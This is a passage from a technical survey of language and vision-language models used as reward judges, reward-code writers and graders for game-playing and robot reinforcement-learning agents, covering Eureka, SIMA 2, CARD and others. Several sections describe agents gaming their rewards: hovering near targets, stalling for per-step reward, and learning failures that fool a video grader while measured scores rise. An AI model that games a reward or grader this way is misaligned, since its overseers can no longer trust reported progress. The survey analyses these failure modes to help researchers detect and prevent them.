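|---|---|---|
| Game only | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect judge | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and a judge that also gives small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and a judge that ignores the order of instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Small rewards given near the right places slowed learning badly. An agent that fell off a cliff close to a target could still collect one. The judge that ignored the order of the instructions hurt learning even more. The agent kept trying to earn the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but most runs never did so.

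Huang and colleagues treat novelty alone as the extreme case of false negatives, a judge that never gives a reward. By that comparison, false negatives do very little harm, since the score falls only from 0.608 to 0.550. Without the novelty bonus, however, taking away the perfect judge reduces success from 100% to 0%. False negatives are therefore nearly harmless only if the agent has another way to explore.

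In a further experiment, one simulated judge missed a given percentage of the subgoals, while another gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The extra rewards did more harm than the missed subgoals. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage allows many more false rewards than missed subgoals.

### A reward that pays once

The remedy from Huang and colleagues is BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It combines a high threshold, a single payment and a discount for rewards that come too easily:

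$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\,p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

Here p(l | τ) is the model's score for how well the recent play τ fulfils instruction l. The bracket is 1 if this score reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. After earning the reward, the agent moves on to the next instruction and can't collect the same reward again.

The threshold is chosen with the aim of recognizing at least 90% of a set of examples in which the play matches the instruction. Because the set contains no failures, this limits how many successes the model misses but not how many failures it accepts.

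The second term, p(l), is the share of steps in the previous round of play on which the model counted the instruction as fulfilled. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98. At 60%, the model is probably responding to something other than climbing, and the reward drops to 0.4. The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A detection that occurs on nearly every step reveals little about what the agent has done.

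| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM−, binary only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− with BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

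Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM−. Nearly all of the improvement comes from MiniGrid. In Crafter, the discount for frequent rewards made the agents worse, because survival requires repeating actions such as drinking.

BiMI by itself still did worse than novelty alone in all three games. Combining the two worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, with scores of 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for novelty alone. The combination was about equal to novelty alone in MiniGrid and far below it in Crafter. Cleaning up the reward therefore made it less harmful, but language gave a clear advantage in only one of the three games.

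### Models that answer questions about the screen

More recent vision-language models can both measure similarity and write answers to questions. A designer can show such a model two screenshots and ask which is closer to the goal, or show it a video and ask whether the agent succeeded. SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, learns from a model's scores for videos of its own play.

Vision-language models can be clearly better than similarity scores at comparing screenshots. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several on pairs of Minecraft images, with 100 queries per task, and then trained agents on rewards learned from a vision-language model's comparisons.

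| Task | Correct labels: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct labels: CLIP | Correct labels: MineCLIP | Agent success: VLM-AR3L | Agent success: MineCLIP | Agent success: dense reward from the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 50% | 45% | 85% | 11% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 62% | 56% | 95% | 31% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 64% | 55% | 70% | 20% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 59% | 39% | 52% | 9% | 58% |

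Gemma 3 12B, one of the newer models, was close to guessing on all four tasks. The success rates are uncertain because each comes from three training runs with five test episodes per run. The comparison may also exaggerate MineCLIP's weakness, since its agents did far worse here than in the experiments of Fan and colleagues, who used a different training procedure.

VLM-AR3L combines a score for the current image with a reward for progress. A small network, trained on the vision-language model's comparisons, predicts whether the current image is closer to the goal than one from a few steps earlier. The agent gets +1 for progress, −1 for moving away and 0 if the network isn't confident. The network's prediction must be the same whichever order the images are in. An agent that repeatedly approaches a cow and backs away should therefore get little reward overall, as it would with potential-based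 shaping.

Judging whether an attempt succeeded is harder. In examples from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robot tasks, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, but only 2 out of 5 to one that had pulled a drawer open. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learned to collect more and more reward from a vision-language model on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it.

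*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models directly in a game, MiniGrid. A program generated successful episodes, then changed one detail of the world and replayed the same actions so that the attempt failed. A good judge should accept the original and reject the altered version. The models saw the frames either combined into one image or as separate images.

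| Judge | Success accepted, one image | Pair judged correctly, one image | Success accepted, separate images | Pair judged correctly, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 22% | 78% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 36% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

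Qwen3-235B accepted two thirds of the successes but never rejected the matching failure, so an agent trained on its reward would learn nothing about the difference. GPT-5.4 rejected almost everything, which avoids false positives but leaves the agent with hardly any reward. Results for GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 depended heavily on how the frames were packaged. The percentages suggest a sample of only about 18 pairs, so small differences between models are unreliable.

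Zhang and colleagues found that part of the problem is basic perception of the grid. This difficulty isn't limited to abstract graphics. Schmid and Frosio found that vision-language models often struggled with simple questions about what was happening in racing games. They tried combining several models' answers and improving the prompts, and found that image resolution, the number of frames and asking several questions at once all affected accuracy.

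In a companion paper, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) trained an agent on recorded play that a vision-language model had labelled with rewards. The agent adjusted its behaviour to the level of reward they requested. Because the recordings are fixed, the agent can't seek out new scenes that fool the model, but it can still learn from any mistaken labels.

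### Confidence thresholds

A model that answers yes or no also assigns a probability to each answer, and the designer can require the probability of "yes" to exceed a threshold higher than 0.5. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, did this for a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on recorded successes and failures. Because its direct answers labelled too many failures as successes, they counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared both the direct answers and the thresholded ones with human labels for 40 attempts.

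| What happened | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | Above 0.8: success | 0.8 or below: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (22 attempts) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18 attempts) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold cut false positives from 8 to 2 and raised false negatives from 7 to 12. The number of correct verdicts barely changed, from 25 to 26, but 83% of the attempts that the model accepted were real successes, up from 65%.

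This suits how Guo and colleagues use the verdicts. They generate 500 simulated attempts per task and train the robot to imitate only the accepted ones, so a missed success wastes little more than some computing time. After two rounds, the average success rate on the real robot rose from 46% to 87%, though they did not test how much the threshold contributed.

The problem is worse for a game-playing agent that starts from scratch, because it almost never succeeds at first. If 1% of its attempts succeed and the judge's error rates match those in the table, only about 1.5% of the rewards would go to real successes with direct answers, and about 4% with the threshold. In the robot test, more than half of the successes the judge reported were real, so its rewards looked much more reliable than they would be early in training.

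Querying the judge less often also reduces false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of frames and its errors are independent, a 500-frame episode has a 99% chance of at least one false reward. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the model therefore judges at most one frame per episode. The method generates pictures of what success should look like, picks the frame that most resembles them, and asks the model whether that frame shows the completed task. This removes hundreds of chances for error, but the chosen frame is the one most likely to be mistaken for a success.

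## Language models that write and revise reward code

When a language model judges messages or screens, either it or a reward model trained on its judgments has to score them as fast as the agent plays. A language model can instead write the reward function as a program that uses quantities such as the agent's position, health or inventory and runs without the language model. The first draft is seldom good enough, so most of these systems train an agent with it, summarize the results in text and prompt the language model to revise the code.

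### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for later work. They treat reward design as a search with a fixed target, called the fitness measure F. It scores a trained policy by, for example, its success rate or forward speed. If A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces under the reward function R, the search looks for

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F\big(A(R)\big)$$

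Training directly on F often fails because F is sparse, so the search looks for a denser reward whose policy scores well on F.

The prompt describes the task, gives general advice on writing rewards, and includes the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. GPT-4 uses this prompt to write 16 reward functions independently. Some may crash, but even if each had a 50% chance of failing, all 16 would fail in only about one batch in 65,000. PPO then trains a policy on each working candidate, and F scores the policies.

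The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with a "reward reflection", a text that lists the values of F and of each reward component at intervals during training. These values help to show which components the policy is learning from. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions. Each search has five rounds, with 80 candidates in total, and the team ran five searches per task.

In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a given angle. The first version of the reward appears to have a sign error, because it adds the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the hand gets more reward for keeping its fingers away. The revision replaces the distance term with one that grows as the fingers get closer. It also makes the reward for rotation steeper and adds a penalty for spinning the object.

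Both the feedback and the repeated rounds improved the results. When GPT-4 received only the values of F as feedback, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than one round of 32.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robotics tasks, none of them games, with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and pairs of hands. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of the 20 in the other.

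The human rewards had an advantage because the benchmark's makers had tuned PPO's settings to suit them. Eureka also had an advantage, because its search chose among many candidates using the same measure later used to compare its rewards with the human ones.

Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. This fits what Booth and colleagues found earlier, that most participants ranked situations sensibly but overlooked how the rewards would add up.

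### A designer, a critic and an analyser in Minecraft

A reward designer has to anticipate many more situations in an open-ended game than in a robot simulator. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in three roles to write rewards for Minecraft.

The designer writes a Python function. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions, and it can store notes for later steps. Li and colleagues fixed the size of the rewards in advance, so the model writes one rule for final outcomes and one for intermediate progress, and only the signs count:

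$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

This means the model doesn't have to choose weights, but it doesn't limit the total reward. Without discounting, eleven steps of apparent progress add up to more reward than one success.

The critic reviews the code before training, up to three times. It looks for programming errors and checks that the code does what the designer's comments describe. For example, a penalty for touching "magma" would never apply, because the game calls the block "lava".

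After training, the analyser reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes and suggests changes. In the search for diamonds, the agent first paced back and forth because the function rewarded movement, so the designer rewarded unvisited places instead. Many agents then died in lava, and the designer added a penalty for having lava in view. As a result, the agent stared up or down, which kept lava out of view but prevented it from exploring. After the designer restricted the viewing angle, the agent learned to turn aside and keep digging.

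These loopholes resemble those in hand-written rewards, but here a language model found and closed them. It could do so because each one showed up within 32 steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser can't diagnose slower failures, such as wandering in a large circle.

The method was tested on three tasks: finding diamond ore underground, walking up to a tree on a plain and walking up to a cow. All the trained agents started from a policy that imitated 153 hours of recorded play.

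| Method | Finds diamond ore | Dies while searching | Reaches tree | Reaches cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 55.6% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Novelty bonus | 39.3% | 55.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 54.0% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

The agents trained only on success rarely died, because they hardly moved. MineCLIP helped little in the diamond search, where tunnels look much alike, but it raised success far above that of imitation alone on the other two tasks.

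In the diamond search, the whole improvement came from revising the reward code. Training with the designer's unchecked first draft lowered the policy's success rate from 38.9% to 35.1%. Adding the critic raised the rate to 40.5%, and adding the analyser as well raised it to 45.2%.

Li and colleagues also used the method to improve several stages of the full task, which starts on the surface with no tools and ends with a diamond. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5%. On plains, where the imitating agent could not collect wood and never succeeded, the rate reached 28.1%.

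### Testing a reward without training on it

Eureka uses most of its compute to train a policy for every candidate. Text2Reward (2023) avoids this by asking for dense reward code in a single query, based on a compact description of the environment. People can then watch the trained agent and suggest corrections. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 48% of Text2Reward's single-query programs did not run, often because they used undefined variables.

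Their own system, CARD, writes one candidate at a time and trains an agent on the first. This produces a collection of trajectories that the environment has marked as successes or failures. When the language model revises the reward, CARD recalculates the rewards for these stored trajectories. A good reward function should rank the successes above the failures:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

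Here |τ| is the length of trajectory τ. In practice, CARD applies a looser test, with a threshold of 0.8 for the share of successes that rank above failures. If the reward passes, CARD trains an agent on it. If it fails, the language model receives that share, along with details of two trajectories, and tries again. The test requires no language-model calls and hardly any computing time.

The test divides each return by episode length because successful episodes usually end early, and a long failure could otherwise collect more reward. But the agent maximizes the total, not the average. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at 0.8 per step, and a failure lasts 200 steps at 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, the averages are about 0.63 and 0.22, so the reward passes the test. The returns are about 32 and 43, so an agent would do better to stall. The later training run can expose this problem, but the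 test alone can't. The test also can't detect a loophole that none of the stored trajectories uses.

On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, CARD matched or beat the other automatic methods, and it beat the expert reward on three. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of the reduction comes from writing one candidate at a time instead of 16. The test could skip few training runs because CARD made only two rounds of revision.

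A third round of revision made performance considerably worse on two of nine tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model was changing a reward that was already good.

### Better searches in 2026

Eureka builds each round on the best candidate from the previous one, so it can abandon a promising idea that scores badly at first. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, instead keep every candidate in a tree, in which each branch holds successive revisions of one reward function. To decide which branch to extend, the program calculates

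$$\text{score} = \bar Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

Q̄ is the best fitness found in the branch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the branch, so the square root favours less-visited branches. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This helps early in the search, when nearly all candidates may have a fitness close to zero. The weight λ falls during the search, which shifts the focus from trying new ideas to improving good ones. The language model extends a branch by changing a reward's structure or weights, reusing parts of other successful candidates, reviewing the branch's history, or trying something deliberately different.

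Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven robot tasks with 80 candidates each. They scaled scores so that training on the fitness measure gets 0 and training on the human reward gets 1. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63.

These averages depend heavily on a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward scores only 0.11 on that task, against 0.04 for the fitness measure, so RF-Agent's result of 0.79 becomes a normalized score of 10.7. Without that task, the GPT-4o averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. RF-Agent still leads, but both methods are much closer to the human rewards than in the full averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent also doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

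Other systems work on the separate terms of a reward. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026), the language model writes several versions of each term, and a program measures how similar they are:

$$U = 1 - \max(S_{\text{text}}, S_{\text{meaning}})$$

S_text compares the code's wording, and S_meaning compares its embeddings. A high U indicates that the versions disagree, so the language model rewrites the term. Bayesian optimization, which finds good settings in few trials, then tunes each term separately.

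On the same kind of scale, the system scored 5.62 on nine robot tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. On 20 two-handed tasks, its success rate was 65.63%, compared with 55.30% for Eureka and 45.90% for human rewards. Mo reports that tuning the terms separately improved the score on the nine robot tasks by an average of 12.4%, and that the uncertainty measure cut training iterations by 20%. These effects seem too small to explain a score twice as high as Eureka's.

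Agreement between versions also doesn't make a term correct, because a model can repeat a mistake across versions. Terms that work well separately can overlap or conflict when combined, as the rewards for kills, gold and experience did in Dota 2.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that methods that rewrite the whole reward function swing between good and bad results from round to round. Their method, MLREF, keeps a pool of reusable reward terms and returns to an earlier version when a revision does much worse. On 17 robot tasks, it improved on earlier methods by 25.2% for locomotion and 6.6% for manipulation.

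### Dividing the task

A reward for a long task is easier to write in pieces. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o divide a robot task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". In the same reply, it writes code that detects the current subtask and a function Φ that measures overall progress. The reward uses this function as a shaping potential:

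$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus for success}$$

This is the formula of Ng, Harada and Russell, so under its conditions a badly written Φ can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Most reward code from language models lacks this guarantee, so mistakes in it can also change which policy is best.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the progress value itself as the reward. The robot's total reward went up during training, but its success rate rose and then fell. This may be because a robot that stops at 90% progress would receive 0.9 at every step. Under the shaping formula, with γ = 0.99, it would lose 0.009 per step. On two difficult tasks, the full method succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method outside robotics.

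*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the game Craftax into skills. Craftax combines Crafter's gathering and crafting with dungeons in the style of NetHack. A language model reads the manual and proposes the skills, such as making a stone pickaxe. For each skill, it lists what the agent needs beforehand and what the skill produces and uses up, then writes code for the reward and for detecting success. A planning program puts the skills in order, and PPO trains a separate policy for each.

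The lists are often wrong at first. The language model's initial figures for getting a diamond were 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron. It corrected these to 9, 5 and 1 using the first successful episodes. The table gives success rates after a billion steps, averaged over five runs. The diamond and plant tasks come from a simpler version of the game.

| Task | Best method without SCALAR | SCALAR |
|---|---|---|
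| Eat a plant | 55.3% | 91.7% |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0% | 9.1% |

Without the corrections, the success rate for diamonds fell to 67.3% and the agent never ate a plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual does not mention that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime. The corrections also helped when the researchers changed the rules. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, the success rate was 5.4% with the old lists and 86.1% with corrected ones.

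SCALAR did worse than the other agents at entering the dungeon. An agent can get there without fighting, so SCALAR learned no skill that involved fighting on the way. The other agents received rewards for every achievement in the game and learned to fight as a by-product. SCALAR's result for the mines also depends on saving the game at the start of each new skill and restarting from there. Without these restarts, the agent reached the mines only 1.3% of the time, although its success with diamonds did not change.

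### Reward code compared with direct judgment

Reward code is much cheaper and faster to run than a language model judge. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) estimate in *The End of Reward Engineering* that a GPT-4 call costs $0.01 to $0.10 and takes 1 to 10 seconds, while a simple reward function takes microseconds. Li and colleagues trained their Minecraft agents for 256,000 frames. At the low end of those estimates, judging every frame with GPT-4 would have cost $2,560 and taken about 71 hours if the calls ran one after another. Motif and ONI avoid most of these calls by training a small reward model on a sample of labels. Searching for good reward code also takes compute, since a search like Eureka's trains dozens of policies to find one reward.

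People can also read and correct reward code. In Eureka's printed example, the penalty for spinning the object starts once the speed exceeds 0.5 but then shrinks as the object spins faster. It is about 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 and almost zero at a speed of 2. Anyone who checks the formula can find this fault, whereas in a neural reward model it would be hidden among the weights. Eureka's automatic search uses only training results, so it can keep such a term if the policy scores well.

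Reward code needs a game state that a program can read. Auto MC-Reward uses exact distances to blocks, which the research version of Minecraft provides. SCALAR needs a symbolic description of the inventory and surroundings. For a commercial game that provides only pictures, someone would have to build a program to extract these facts from the pictures, and that program's errors would carry over into the reward.

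Some aims are also hard to express in code even when the state is available. A program can count dropped keys or measure the distance to a cow, but one that recognizes polite negotiation or an attractive building is much harder to write. A model may judge either from examples. In the comparison by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, reward code worked in fewer domains than pairwise judgments did. Designers can combine the two approaches, using code for whatever the game records and a judge for the rest.

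### Does this end reward engineering?

Su and colleagues argue that hand-crafted rewards for coordinating several agents are "becoming obsolete". In their proposal, people would describe the goal in ordinary language, and language models would write and adapt the rewards. Their evidence includes Eureka and CARD, whose original experiments used single-agent problems or standard robot tasks rather than teams of learning agents. They propose five experiments to test the claim but report no results from them. They also list obstacles, including ambiguous instructions and unsafe rewards.

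CARD takes its successes and failures from the environment, so someone must already have written a check for success, although CARD has been described as using a language model to judge whether behaviour matches the goal. The other systems also depend on human choices of this kind. Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF need a fitness measure to select candidates. The progress reward includes a bonus for success, and Li and colleagues defined success in the diamond search as coming within two units of the ore.

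A fitness measure is easier to write than a dense reward, because it can be sparse and needs no weights for intermediate steps. For the key-and-door game, it can check whether the door is open. These methods therefore save designers much of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed. They don't help if the measure itself is wrong, because a better search would then find a bad reward sooner. If a designer used the CoastRunners score as the fitness measure, the search would select a reward that teaches the boat to circle in the lagoon, because that boat scores higher than one that finishes the race.

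Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness measure may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may not have one. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait.

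## Training on attempts that a model has graded or rewritten

The methods described so far turn a model's verdict into a reward, and an algorithm such as PPO then searches for behaviour that increases it. A designer can instead use verdicts to choose training examples. The agent attempts a task many times, a model grades the recordings, and the agent learns to imitate its highest-graded attempts. The model can also write a better attempt than any the agent has made.

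### Imitating the best attempts

Imitation makes the recorded actions more probable. With grades, some recordings count for more than others, and training maximizes

$$\sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a_t after the observation o_t, and w(τ) is the weight of trajectory τ. Filtered imitation sets w to 1 if the grade s(τ) reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Weighted imitation keeps every attempt but favours the better ones, for example with

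$$w(\tau) = e^{s(\tau)/\beta}$$

If β is 25, an attempt with a grade of 100 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a grade of 50. A larger β makes the weights more equal.

This method suits agents built from language models because it trains them in the same way as predicting text. It needs no value function and no reward for individual steps. But the agent must succeed occasionally, or the filter will accept no attempts for it to imitate. The agent also learns to copy everything in an accepted attempt, including detours.

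If the current policy made the attempts, the first update after filtering points in the same direction as a basic policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt. A false positive therefore has the same effect in both methods, so filtering doesn't make the grader's mistakes less important.

### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) used graded attempts to improve an agent in large 3D games. The agent is a small Gemini model that sees the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. Before training on graded attempts, it learned from recordings of human play, then from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Without this earlier training, the same small model completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

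The team then put the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of all earlier training. Three models work together there:

- A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve. It can also use earlier grades to choose tasks that practise weak skills.
- The agent attempts the task.
- Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a grade from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A grade of 50 or more counts as success.

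The team adjusted the rubric's wording on a small set of recordings until the grades agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts. The agent then trained on its own graded attempts, and the cycle repeated.

The team ran this process on a fixed list of tasks, to measure improvement separately from task selection. The list included gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a building's menu. At the start, the agent reached a grade of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it reached that grade on all of them, and its average grade exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

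In a second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that advance the game. The agent had struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on it. A person then instructed the trained agent through the game's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings that a player needs before the first villager arrives. The agent got much further than it had before this training and built a shelter within an hour.

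The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a description or picture. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its grades rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The SIMA Team does not explain how the agent learned from the grades. It may have imitated only the attempts that reached 50, weighted attempts by their grades, or used the grades as rewards. Filtering at 50 would give a clumsy success as much weight as an efficient one, while weighting by grade would favour the efficient one. Without this detail, other researchers can't tell which part of the method produced the improvement.

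### Measuring progress with the training grader

The same Gemini grader supplied both the training signal and the scores in the curves for the fixed tasks. A rising curve therefore shows that the agent earned higher grades, but not necessarily that it completed more tasks.

A simple model of repeated filtering shows how the two can separate. Suppose a share x_i of the agent's attempts are of kind i, and the grader accepts that kind with probability q_i. If the agent perfectly imitates the accepted attempts, the share after k rounds is

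$$x_i^{(k)} = \frac{x_i\, q_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j x_j\, q_j^{\,k}}$$

When an agent is trained repeatedly on the attempts that a grader accepts, the kind of attempt with the highest acceptance rate eventually becomes the most common, even if it is a failure. For example, an agent might succeed in 10% of its attempts and fail obviously in 85%. The other 5% are failures that look convincing on video, such as stopping beside an object that resembles a rain collector. If the grader accepts 80% of the successes, 95% of the convincing failures and 10% of the obvious ones, the convincing failures will eventually become the most common.

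| Rounds of training | Real successes | Convincing failures | Obvious failures | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 38% | 7% | 81% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% | 0% | 88% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0% | 91% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, but the real success rate peaks early and then falls by half. These numbers are invented, and the ASKA results don't show that this happened there. However, a chart of the grader's verdicts would look much the same whether or not the real success rate had fallen.

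The ASKA rubric rewards direct action as well as completion, so part of the rise in grades could come from the agent wandering less. That may also help explain how the agent overtook experienced players, who have no reason to avoid unnecessary steps. If each task's grade is an average over several attempts, reaching 50 doesn't mean that the agent usually succeeds, because one attempt graded 100 and another graded 10 average 55.

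The technology tree is a more independent check, because a shelter appears only if the agent has gathered the materials and built it, whatever grade Gemini gives the video. However, a person chose each instruction, so the result depends on that person's planning as well as the agent's skills. It also covers one route through one game. The improvement in Genie 3 is weaker evidence because it is again measured by grades, and a habit that earns high grades in a city could also earn them in a forest.

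The team could have tested the later versions of the agent with either of two better methods it had already used. Before this training, it tested the agent in ASKA with programs that detected success by reading text on the screen. On some tasks, these programs required the text to stay visible for several seconds, so that an agent couldn't pass by briefly opening the right menu. In other games, five people rated each video.

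Even a small human check would help. In the example above, people who watched only the accepted attempts would find that 38% were real successes at the start, 54% after two rounds and 23% after ten. With 100 videos from each round, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the decline. Checking the grader only once, before training, would miss the problem because convincing failures were still rare then.

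### A similar loop with an independent check

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested filtered imitation in Game Boy games and measured the results without the judge. The agent could practise in one game from each of five series, including Pokémon, The Legend of Zelda and Bomberman, and was tested on that game and a second one it had never played. Each of the 500 test tasks had a program that compared screen images to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

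One model, Gemma 4 31B, proposed the practice tasks, attempted them and judged the attempts. It tried each task up to five times, with 50 button presses per attempt. To judge an attempt, it described short pieces of the video without seeing the task, combined the descriptions, and used the result and the last eight frames to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. It passed between 35% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the game.

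The agent then practised the tasks it had passed from slightly different starting positions, which the program created by pressing five random buttons. While practising, it could read written advice from its earlier success. The researchers kept only the episodes that the model judged successful, removed the advice from the records, and trained the model to imitate its own actions. They tested the trained model with the same supervisor as before, an untrained copy of Gemma that set subgoals and gave hints.

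| Test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All ten games | 40.7% | 22.6% |
| Pokémon Red (practised) | 38.8% | 8.2% |
| Pokémon Crystal (not practised) | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| Zelda: Oracle of the Seasons (not practised) | 40.0% | 14.0% |

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model often misjudged whether it had completed a practice task. That would explain a lack of progress more easily than a collapse. If the model accepted attempts at random, it would be imitating its typical play and should stay about as good as before. To get much worse, it would have to imitate attempts that are worse than usual or lose abilities during training.

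The second explanation probably accounts for some of the fall. Performance dropped more in the games the model had not practised, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. Many of the practice tasks were also trivial, such as opening the game menu, so a model that imitates attempts at them may get worse at longer tasks.

The result shows that a model can train on attempts it has approved and become a much worse player. Only the separate check revealed the decline. This doesn't mean that SIMA 2's improvement wasn't real, because SIMA 2 started with far more training in games and its grader used a rubric that the team had fitted to human preferences.

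A model can also learn from attempts without changes to its weights. In the same study, Gemma wrote guides to each game, based on stretches of play in which a separate agent had found something new. Reading the guides raised the average only from 40.7% to 41.5%, with large gains in some games and large losses in others. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) studies agents for visual games. A model revises a program between attempts, and the program then plays without the model. This avoids training the model further, which usually requires data and rewards for each new game.

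### Turning a failure into a success at something else

A filter discards failed attempts, although they often contain useful information. Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, recovers some of it by changing the goal. If an agent sets out for a key but ends up at a door, the method relabels the attempt as a successful example of reaching the door. The new label is correct by definition, so the method doesn't need a judge.

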